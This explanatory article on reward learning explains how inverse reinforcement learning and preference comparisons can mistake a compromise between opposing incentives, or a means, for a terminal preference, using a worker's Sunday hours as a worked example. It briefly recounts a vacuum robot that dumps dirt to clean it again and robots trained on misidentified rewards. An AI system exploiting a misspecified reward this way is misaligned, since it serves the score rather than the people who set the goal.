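# How to tell a terminal preference from a compromise between opposing incentives in reward learning

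## Background: how machines learn what people want from what they do

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers, from people's behaviour or judgements, a function that scores outcomes by how much someone wants them. Engineers then use that function as the target for another system, such as a robot, a route planner or a chatbot. But people's behaviour is often a compromise between two opposing incentives. The learned function can score the compromise as something the person wants for its own sake, and a system built to raise the score will then keep producing that compromise after the incentives have changed.

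### Why engineers learn a reward instead of writing one

A reward function takes an outcome, or an action in a situation, and returns a number, higher for better. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get the highest total reward it can over time. The function is easy to write for a game like Go, where a win scores one and a loss scores zero. Most of what people want from machines is harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to define "properly scrambled" in those terms.

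People who try to write a reward function by hand can end up rewarding the wrong thing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. It does this because the reward its designers wrote is close to what they wanted but not the same, not because the robot is broken.

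A designer who lists all the right considerations must still decide how much each one counts. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This leaves out the gap to the cars in front and behind. If the designer adds the gap, she has to decide how many metres of it are worth a given difference in speed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an encyclopedia entry by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, adds lane preference, frequency of lane changes and distance from the curb to the things a driver has to balance. Few drivers could write down how much weight they give each factor, even though they balance them every day.

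Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an especially clear case of a missing reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem with every standard component except the reward. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or fragment, and its result is known exactly. But nothing outside the model corresponds to winning a game, so developers have to build the reward from human data.

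### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

One source of evidence about what people want is a demonstration, which is a record of someone acting. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with this behaviour and looks for a reward under which it is optimal, or nearly so. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for doing this.

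A common version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ measures something about the situation, such as speed or the gap to the next car, and each w is a weight that the program must find. The program starts with initial values for the weights, computes how someone with those weights would behave, compares the result with the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the predicted behavior roughly matches the demonstrations.

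The method works at scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned from the trips of people using the app for navigation. Their routes reflect a balance among traffic, distance, hills, safety, scenery and road condition, which nobody asked them to state. The planner reproduced the driver's exact route on about 50% of car trips with the learned reward, up from about 43% with the previous hand-designed scoring. The reported relative gain was 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

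Arora and Doshi relay the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a reward transfers to new conditions better than copied behaviour does. A copied routine may be useless after a small change in the surroundings, whereas someone who knows what the expert was after can work out what to do in the new conditions. This is a large part of the appeal of inferring rewards from behaviour. It is also why a mistaken reward can do harm, since engineers use the reward in conditions that the demonstrations never covered.

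An algorithm can imitate an expert well without learning the correct reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Ng and Russell had already explained that this is possible because any observed behaviour is optimal under many different rewards.

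A learned reward describes what a person wants, and a machine need not adopt those wants as its own. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches someone in the kitchen in the morning can infer that she wants coffee. The robot should bring her some without coming to want coffee itself.

### Inferring a reward from comparisons

People can recognise some behaviours that they can't demonstrate, such as the movements of a many-jointed robot. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the one that looked closer to the goal. Each choice typically took three to five seconds. On the simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for substantial progress, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip.

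Chatbot developers use the same idea with text. A rater reads two replies to one prompt and marks the better. The developers then train a reward model, usually a neural network that gives one number per reply, to agree with the raters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard link between the numbers and the choices. It is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two replies, then

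P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x) − r(y)

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose one reply scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that raters will pick the higher-scoring reply with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' points predicting how often one beats the other.

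Developers train the model by adjusting the network so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The predictions depend only on these differences, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own.

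*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models. It also warns against treating raters' choices as ground truth, because raters work under instructions and time pressure, reasonable people may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label records which reply won, but not which qualities decided it or how much each one mattered. The training process has to reconstruct that information from patterns across many comparisons, a limit that bears directly on compromises.

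Demonstrations and comparisons have more in common than it may seem. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set of options, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(choice) = e^(β·r(choice)) / the sum of e^(β·r(option)) over all options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. In a comparison, the set contains two options, and with β = 1 the formula is again the Bradley-Terry model. In a demonstration, the set contains everything the person could have done. This set is usually unspecified, so the learner has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

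### Preferences, drives and compromises

Both methods produce a score, but the score alone does not show why the person chose as she did. We need to define a few more terms to describe her reasons.

A *terminal preference* is wanting something for its own sake. Someone who plays the piano alone, with no concert coming up, probably has one. An *instrumental preference* is wanting something because it leads to something else, as when people want a dental appointment to keep their teeth healthy. A person can have both kinds of preference for the same activity. For example, a cyclist may love riding and also need to get to work.

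Lambert quotes an account of a related distinction in reinforcement learning between primary rewards, which evolution has hard-wired into animals, and secondary rewards, which act as rewards because they predict primary ones. "Primary" matches "terminal" only loosely, because it describes where a reward came from, while "terminal" describes what a person wants something for. Many terminal preferences, such as the one for the piano, have no obvious hard-wiring behind them.

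An *incentive* is a feature of the situation that rewards or penalises an option, such as a parking fee or a discount on the early train. A *drive* is a motive within the chooser that pulls towards or away from an option, such as hunger or a fear of heights. An incentive works only by acting on a drive. A parking fee influences people because they would rather keep their money, and they would still want to keep it if the city abolished the fee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the version economists study, in which an employer sets incentives so that an employee with desires of her own acts for the employer's profit.

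A *compromise* is a choice determined by the balance between opposing drives. For example, a driver might keep forty metres behind the lorry ahead because that distance balances her wish to arrive soon against her wish to stay safe. She doesn't value the distance itself. The *trade-off weight* is how much one drive counts against another in producing the choice. A more cautious driver in the same hurry gives safety a larger weight and keeps sixty metres back. The weights in the inverse reinforcement learning formula are trade-off weights in this sense if the features correspond to the drives, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will.

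### The worker's Sundays

Consider a worker who does part of her job on Sundays. Call the number of hours x. Her employer notices who answers messages at the weekend, and this pressure pulls her towards work with strength p per hour, so x hours are worth px to her. On the other side is the time she loses with her family, which costs her k times x². Because of the square, each extra hour hurts more than the one before. An hour before the children wake up costs little, while a fifth hour takes most of the afternoon. Her choices follow

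U(x) = px − kx²

Here p is the strength of the incentive, and k is a trade-off weight: it sets how heavily her wish to be with her family counts against her wish to stay in good standing at work. The current value of p belongs to the *context*, the conditions under which she makes the choice. With p = 6 and k = 1 the figures are these:

| Hours of Sunday work | Pull of the pressure (6x) | Cost in family time (x²) | U(x) |
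| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

She settles at three hours, because the third hour gains her 6 and loses her 5, while a fourth would gain her 6 and lose her 7. Allowing fractions of an hour gives the same answer, because the slope of U is p − 2kx, which reaches zero at x = p/2k = 3.

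A real person would not work exactly three hours every Sunday. Under the choice rule of Jeon and colleagues, with β = 1 and the seven options in the table, she works three hours on about 56% of Sundays and two or four hours on about 21% each. If someone asks her to compare a three-hour Sunday with a two-hour one, which differ in U by 1, she picks the three-hour Sunday 73% of the time.

Another explanation can fit the same Sundays equally well. Perhaps she likes three quiet hours of work, when she can think a problem through without interruption. Two hours would be too short to get into it, and four would tire her. On this account, she has a terminal preference for working three hours on Sundays that has nothing to do with her employer.

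Suppose she uses a software assistant to plan her Sundays, and it has learned from a year of them. While the pressure p stays at 6, reserving three hours for work is right under both explanations. Then a new manager tells the staff not to work weekends, and p drops to zero. If the three hours were a compromise, her best Sunday now has no work in it, and an assistant that still reserves them takes away 9 units of family time each week with no benefit to her. If she likes working those three hours, an assistant that clears them removes a part of the day she was looking forward to.

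## Decide what would count as a preference and what as a compromise

The worker's three hours could reflect a terminal preference or a compromise, and the designers of her assistant need a rule for telling which. A workable rule is to count a choice as a compromise if it shifts when one of the incentives behind it strengthens, weakens or disappears, and as a terminal preference if it stays the same.

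### The criterion applied to the worker

If the three hours are a compromise, her hours follow x = p/(2k). With k = 1, raising the pressure p from 6 to 10 takes her from three hours to five. If she simply likes working for three hours, and nothing else affects her Sundays, she should still work three hours after the change.

Many people will fall somewhere in between. The worker may feel the pressure, miss her family and also like working for three hours. Let m be the strength of her liking for three hours as such, so that she loses m(x − 3)² by working any other amount:

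U(x) = px − kx² − m(x − 3)²

This is highest at x = (p + 6m) / (2k + 2m). With p = 6 and k = 1, the answer is three hours for every value of m, so her usual Sunday gives no clue to how much she likes it. Other levels of pressure do:

| Strength of her liking for three hours (m) | Hours at p = 0 | Hours at p = 6 | Hours at p = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.5 |
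| 9 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.2 |

When m = 0, she has no liking for three hours, and her choice is a pure compromise. As m grows, her hours stay closer to three whatever her employer does. The difference between a preference and a compromise is therefore a matter of degree, and an observer should measure how far the choice moves, not just check whether it moves. A worker with m = 3 likes working three hours, but she still works an extra half hour when the pressure rises to 10.

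The comparison works best when only one incentive changes. Suppose a busy season doubles the pressure to work in the same month that a new baby doubles her reluctance to be away from home. Now p = 12 and k = 2, and she still works three hours, although they are as much a compromise as before.

How soon the worker changes her behavior also matters. If she gives up Sunday work within a month of the new manager's announcement, the pressure was probably what kept her doing it. If she stops five years later, her tastes may have changed, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists habit and ageing among the things that change what people want.

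### Cases that are easy to confuse with a compromise

A parent with two free hours in the evening gives one to each child. When one child has an exam the next day, she gives that child half an hour of the other's time. Like the worker's three hours, the even split isn't something she values for its own sake. But she endorses both of the concerns she is trading off and wouldn't want to lose either, whereas the worker might be delighted to stop worrying about who answers messages on Sunday.

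Philosophers distinguish a partial preference, which ranks options in one respect, from a total preference, which ranks them all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing a building design, where the considerations include cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety. A client who weighs these up and picks a mid-priced design has a total preference for it. But she has no terminal preference for mid-priced buildings, and with a larger budget she might pick another design.

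A liking for moderation can also produce a middle course. Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of a collection of philosophical essays, describes a woman called Kate who declines a friend's chocolates after a good meal because she "has had enough". She may be content to stop there. Or she may be watching her weight or not want to take time off work, in which case she is giving up a little enjoyment to get more of something else. The philosopher Michael Slote calls this "instrumentally rational satisficing" (to satisfice is to settle for what is good enough). If Kate likes moderation itself, she will still decline chocolates offered on a day when they would affect neither her weight nor her work.

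An instrumental preference depends on a belief about what an option leads to, and it can exist without an opposing incentive. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop caring which toothpaste she buys, even though the price and her wish for healthy teeth haven't changed. Instrumental preferences can also be part of a compromise. For example, the worker wants to answer messages on Sunday for the sake of her standing at work.

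External limits are the most likely to mislead someone who applies the criterion carelessly. Suppose the pressure is 10, so the worker would like to work five hours, but her office building closes after three. She still works three hours if the pressure rises to 12 or falls to 8, because even at 8 she would like to stay for four. An observer who tried only these two changes would conclude that she has a firm preference for three hours. Her hours change only if the pressure falls below 6 or the building stays open longer.

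### Stability and endorsement

We can know whether someone would make the same choice under different incentives without knowing whether she is glad that a particular drive moves her, since two people who behave identically can differ on this.

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, gave philosophers terms for this second question. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on her work. She has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, because she wants the desire to concentrate to be the one that moves her to act.

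Frankfurt illustrated the idea with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and she wants the desire to abstain to win. The addict Frankfurt called a wanton has the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is happy to want the drug. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, if a desire to abstain ever took over, he would do whatever was necessary to get the desire for the drug back.

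Suppose a woman has smoked five cigarettes a day for years. She craves more but worries about her lungs. If a nicotine patch weakens the craving and she drops to two a day, then five was a compromise, however many years it lasted. If she wears the patch and still smokes five, one with each of her four coffees and one after dinner, she probably likes those five occasions for their own sake.

Her response to the patch doesn't show whether she endorses her craving. An unwilling smoker wants her worry to override the craving completely, so the right number of cigarettes by her own standards is zero. A willing smoker would miss the craving, and a wanton has no view about it. All three could smoke a steady five a day and drop to two with a patch, but only the unwilling smoker would be glad of the patch on reflection.

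A choice can also be stable without the person endorsing it. Someone who enjoys malicious gossip for its own sake, in every job and every circle of friends, has a terminal preference for it even if she wishes she didn't.

Frankfurt's test may not be the only way to decide which drives are a person's own. Scanlon points out that a desire may be a person's own because of its role in her life, or its relation to her other desires, even if she never freely adopted it. A parent's love for her children is probably like this. She didn't choose it, and she may never have asked herself whether she approves of it. A designer who must decide which drives an assistant should serve will need some such test, because the worker's or the smoker's behaviour doesn't show which drives are their own.

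A person who values balance is a harder case than the smoker. A second worker might also spend three hours at her desk on Sunday, because she thinks a good day includes some work, some company and some rest. She continues when the manager lifts the pressure, so by the criterion she has a terminal preference for three hours of work. But on a Sunday with only six free hours, she may work for two, although no incentive has changed. She prefers a mixed day for its own sake, and three hours is how much work such a day usually includes. The criterion gives the right answer only if the observer describes the option as the person sees it.

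An example from the economist Amartya Sen, retold in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016), shows how to tell whether someone prefers a middle option or chooses it as a compromise. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small one, so he has no fixed preference for medium apples. At home, where he has nobody to be polite to, he would choose larger apples over smaller ones. His choice of the medium apple was a compromise between appetite and manners. Someone who liked moderation would take the medium apple at home too.

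### Objection: a stable trade-off simply is a preference

Some economists would reject the distinction. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, an approach known as revealed preference. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version in 2008. Reward learning has inherited part of this position. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many machine learning systems assume people's preferences can be derived more or less directly from their choices.

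Applied to the worker, the argument goes like this:

1. The only evidence about what she prefers is what she chooses.
2. If two accounts of her preferences imply the same choices, they are the same account.
3. Any utility function contains rates of exchange. Hers fixes how much family time she will give up for a given gain in her standing at work.
4. "She works three hours because two pulls balance there" and "she prefers three hours" imply the same choices.
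5. Therefore her stable trade-off simply is a preference for three hours.

The fourth premise is false. The two explanations imply the same choice only while the pressure stays at 6. An economist who cares only about choices must still treat them as different if he counts the choices she would make in other conditions. They also differ in what would help her, because once the pressure has gone, her assistant should clear her Sundays under one explanation and leave them alone under the other.

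Dietrich and List reject the first two premises as well. They argue that the evidence available to a science grows over time, as it did when microscopes improved, and that economists have no good reason to exclude what people say about themselves or what physiologists can measure. They also argue that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. On this view, there can be a fact about why the worker works on Sundays even if her choices don't reveal it. One way to find out is to ask her, since her answer is evidence even though it may be mistaken or evasive. In a book on preference in economics, Hausman (2011) also criticises attempts to define preferences by choices.

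Anyone who replies in this way has to grant the third premise. The worker's preferences concern her standing and her family, and include how much of one she would trade for the other, but they don't include a preference for three hours. Anyone who gives this reply should also grant that if the pressure will never change, the distinction makes no difference to what an assistant should do, and a score that peaks at three hours is good enough.

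The economist can also describe each option together with its context, so that "three hours under pressure" and "three hours without pressure" become two options. Dietrich and List mention such "extended alternatives" as one way to make sense of the dinner guest. The worker can then rank all her options consistently, and all her choices count as preferences again. This is a good way to write the distinction down, but a program that has only records of hours cannot use it, because those records leave out the context.

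### Objection: every preference is a balance of drives further down

The opposite objection accepts compromises and denies that there is anything else:

1. Every preference comes from simpler drives. A liking for the piano might come from pleasure in the sound and a wish to master something difficult, held in check by fatigue.
2. These drives vary, and a large enough change in any of them would move the choice.
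3. A choice that moves when one of the pulls behind it changes is a compromise.
4. Therefore every preference is a compromise, and nobody has a terminal preference for anything.

The first two premises have some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones. It also describes a 1977 paper in which George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that apparent changes of taste, such as addictions, habits and fashions, can come from stable underlying preferences when prices and incomes change. If they are right, many of the tastes people report are responses to their surroundings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also treat preferences as something people construct from reasons and values.

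It is best to draw the distinction relative to a range of conditions. An option is terminally preferred within a range if the person keeps wanting it for its own sake throughout that range. A pianist may want to play in any season and any job, but stop wanting to during a severe depression. If a program will only be used across changes of season and job, its designer can treat the wish to play as terminal.

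If the worker's three hours are a pure compromise with k = 1, an assistant that always reserves three hours leaves her worse off than her best Sunday at pressure p by (3 − p/2)². This loss is at most 0.01 while the pressure stays between 5.8 and 6.2, but it rises to 1 at a pressure of 4 and 9 at zero. Treating the three hours as terminal is therefore harmless in an assistant she will use for a month under the same manager, but a serious error in one she will keep for ten years.

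Preferences can also help explain behavior even though they have lower-level causes. Dietrich and List make a similar point against economists who hope to replace explanations based on beliefs and desires with ones based on brain processes. The fact that higher-level things depend on lower-level ones doesn't mean that a lower-level theory can explain what the higher-level theory does. For example, someone who wants to know whether the pianist will play tonight learns more from hearing that she loves playing than from a description of her neurons.

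The drawback of this reply is that no preference counts as terminal in an absolute sense, and the classification depends partly on where engineers plan to use the reward. They can get that wrong, and if they expect the pressure to stay near 6 but it drops to zero, the old records will contain no warning.

The reply also doesn't rule out that the worker has no fixed k. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that people assign weights to their reasons while deciding, rather than discovering weights that were already there. If he was right, her trade-offs could change even when the range of conditions is held constant.

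### Whether the drives are inner agents

The word "compromise" suggests two parties who bargain, and some writers take this picture fairly literally. Plato and Bishop Butler both compared conflict within a person to conflict among the citizens of a state. More recently, *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post from the MATS research programme, proposes treating a person's preferences as competing sub-agents. It describes Bob, a vegan who also wants to be a good member of his family, and whose family cooks him chicken for Christmas. Whichever way he decides, he feels guilty about the preference that lost. If he eats the chicken, he may later give money to an animal charity, and if he refuses, he may make a special effort to be grateful. The post takes this as a sign that the losing preference is still competing for influence over his actions.

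A comment under the post adds the example of a drinker who wakes up with a hangover. His wish to get things done gives him a reason to swear off drink for good, and his wish to have fun is too short-term to give him a reason not to. The commenter admits that plenty of people keep partying for years anyway.

Most conflicts between values don't look like bargaining, though. A woman whose friend has written a bad novel wants to be both honest and kind, so she looks for a tactful thing to say. She doesn't agree to be honest today in return for being kind next week. Similarly, when a driver keeps forty metres behind a lorry, her hurry and her caution both affect the distance she chooses, much as a radiator and a draughty window both affect the temperature of a room. This doesn't require a negotiation between a hasty part of her and a cautious part. A person also has so many overlapping habitual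 desires that sorting them into a few inner characters would usually be arbitrary.

The agent description is more useful when one drive leads someone to interfere with another. A smoker who hides her cigarettes from herself, or promises herself a treat for getting through the day without one, is doing this. A formula with fixed weights would miss it, because she is trying to change the weights. Bob's guilt is weaker evidence, since a single person with no inner agents can also regret what he gave up in making a decision. The invariance criterion doesn't depend on how this debate turns out, because it requires only pulls whose strength can change.

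The choice of description does affect the mathematics. If each inner party only ranks the options, combining the rankings raises the same problem as combining votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1986 result by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause that no rule for combining them meets four plausible conditions and also yields a complete and consistent overall ranking. The worker's formula avoids this problem by assuming that both of her pulls can be measured in the same units. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit exists. If the worker cannot say, even roughly, how much time with her children would make up for a lost promotion, there may be no value of k for a program to find.

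## See how reward learning records a compromise as a preference

Each explanation of the worker's Sundays assigns a score to x hours of work. If the three hours are a compromise, the score is 6x − x². If she simply likes working three hours and loses (x − 3)² by working any other amount, the score is −(x − 3)². The two formulas look different, but multiplying out the square shows that they are almost the same:

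6x − x² = 9 − (x − 3)²

The compromise score is 9 higher than the liking score for any number of hours. A constant gap does not affect her choices, so a program that has only her choices as data cannot detect it.

### The same choices under both explanations

Take three hours against four. If she is compromising, the scores are 9 and 8. If she likes three hours, they are 0 and −1. The difference is 1 either way, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so she picks three hours with probability 0.73 under both explanations. Other pairs behave the same way:

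| Comparison | Difference if a compromise | Difference if a liking | Chance she picks the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 hours or 4 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 hours or 4 | 8 − 8 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 hours or 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | −1 − (−4) = 3 | 0.95 |
| 1 hour or 6 | 5 − 0 = 5 | −4 − (−9) = 5 | 0.99 |

Demonstrations don't distinguish the two explanations either. In the choice rule of Jeon and colleagues, the extra 9 multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by e⁹. These factors cancel, so she works three hours on 56% of Sundays under both explanations.

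*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states the general rule for chatbots that adding an amount to the reward leaves the probability of every choice unchanged if the amount depends only on the prompt. Here the Sunday with its pressure corresponds to the prompt, the hours to the reply, and 9 to the amount added.

The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. For any pressure p and trade-off weight k,

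px − kx² = p²/4k − k(x − p/2k)²

so a compromise of this form always looks like a liking for p/2k hours. It doesn't depend on the squares either. While the pressure stays fixed, any compromise is some function of the hours, and a reward model that takes only the hours as input can copy that function. The squares just make the copy easy to recognise as a liking for three hours.

The reward model therefore makes no error about the Sundays in its data. But its peak at three hours looks like her own preference, even though it incorporates the 6, which was a fact about her employer.

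### Why more data and better test scores don't help

Suppose the engineers collect ten years of Sundays instead of one, all at the same pressure. They can estimate more precisely how often she picks three hours over four. But both explanations predict 73%, so each new comparison supports them equally.

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the option the person chose. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes this accuracy as the main way of evaluating reward models, and warns that it can mislead when the test prompts and replies differ from those the model will score in use. If the worker's test set contains every pair of her seven options equally often, both explanations score about 89%. No reward function can do better, because the remaining 11% comes from her inconsistency. A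 developer who saw a model score 89% would therefore have no reason to suspect the model.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that high accuracy can be misleading. They trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. The learned reward reached 97.6% accuracy on held-out comparisons, but a robot trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the model had learned to reward reducing a signed distance that keeps falling as the spoon goes past the mouth. The robot therefore tended to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In a target-reaching task, a learned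 reward with 96.6% accuracy produced an arm that spun very fast and succeeded in 10% of attempts, against 83% with the true reward.

These robots had enough information to work out the true reward, and examples from behind the head could have exposed the mistake. The worker's assistant is worse off because its data contain no record of the pressure.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected test error guarantees behaviour not much worse than the best possible. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, a reward model at that level can still lead to very poor behaviour on some realistic data distributions. The guarantee is of little help to the worker because, although her assistant's error is as low as it can be on Sundays at a pressure of 6, a test set drawn from those Sundays cannot measure its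 error on a Sunday without pressure.

### What happens when the pressure changes

The assistant's learned reward still peaks at three hours after the manager has changed the pressure. The table compares it with what the worker wants if the three hours were a compromise:

| Pressure | Hours she wants | Hours the assistant reserves | Her loss | Chance she picks 4 hours over 3 | Model's prediction |
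| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

With the pressure gone, the three hours lower her score by 9, as before. If the pressure doubles, her score is 12x − x², which reaches its maximum of 36 at six hours. Three hours give her 27, so she again loses 9, this time mostly in standing at work. If asked to choose between three and six hours, she would now pick six with a probability above 99.9%, and the model would predict three with the same confidence.

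The pressure matters because it is multiplied by the hours she works. If a gloomy manager made every Sunday worse by the same amount, however long she worked, that amount would cancel out of each comparison and the program could safely ignore it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that context is rarely this harmless. In their example, the reward for concise replies falls with the square of the distance from an ideal length, which is shorter for a summary than for creative writing. A model trained only on summaries could learn to favor short replies and then favor them for stories too.

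Recording the pressure helps only if the pressure varies. Engineers could add it to the model's inputs, but if it were 6 on every Sunday in the data, the model would have no examples of how her choices change with it. The model's score for a Sunday with no pressure would depend on how the network happened to extrapolate.

The engineers also can't avoid the problem by assuming that every steady choice is a compromise. If the worker does like three hours, as strongly as in the formula above, an assistant that clears her Sundays when the pressure ends also leaves her worse off by 9.

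### A related error: treating means as ends

A program can also mistake an instrumental preference for a terminal one when there is no compromise. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she loves ice cream and chooses vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

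Their analysis distinguishes the *reward* of a state, which is what the person gets from being in it, from its *value*. The value is the total reward she can expect from that state onwards, measured against the long-run average, if the agent acts as well as possible. An agent is any system that chooses actions, such as a robot. In chess, taking the opponent's queen may give no reward to a player who cares only about winning, but it usually leads to a high-value position.

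A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V if, after rescaling, it is a mixture of the two:

a·r̂ + c = (1 − b)·r + b·V, with a > 0 and 0 < b ≤ 1

The number b is the *degree of conflation*. When b is close to 0, the learned reward is almost correct, and when b = 1, the program has mistaken the value for the reward. The constants a and c only stretch and shift the scores, so they don't affect which behaviour is best. The definition assumes that V isn't a stretched and shifted copy of r.

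One might expect this error to be harmless or even useful, because an agent that earns reward for progress should make progress. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous, using an example with three states:

- The common state has reward 0. When the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental goal has reward −1. The agent can stay there or move straight to the terminal goal.
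- The terminal goal has a large reward M. The agent then returns to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible average.

Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1. Under this learned reward, a full circuit earns 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there indefinitely, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any mistaken reward above about 0.99 has the same effect, because reaching the terminal goal commits the agent to another long wait.

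With these numbers, a degree of conflation just above 0.02 is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, traps the agent if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

### How comparisons produce the error

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in the conference version of the same paper, also prove that a standard way of fitting comparisons can take value for reward. The theorem has five assumptions:

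1. The person scores a short clip of behaviour by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends, and chooses between clips by the logistic rule.
2. The program assumes that she counts only the reward within the clip.
3. Each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state.
4. The comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain of other states.
5. The program has unlimited data and can give each state any score.

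The learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1. Both clips begin in the same state, so that state's reward cancels, and her choice depends only on the values of the two states where the clips end. Because the program has no term for value, it fits her choice by giving those states different rewards. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent is trapped whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

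The first assumption is plausible. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, observe that someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure will naturally prefer a clip in which it gets closer, even if the clip ends before it arrives. They also note that the reward functions Christiano and colleagues learned from human comparisons expressed anticipated rewards.

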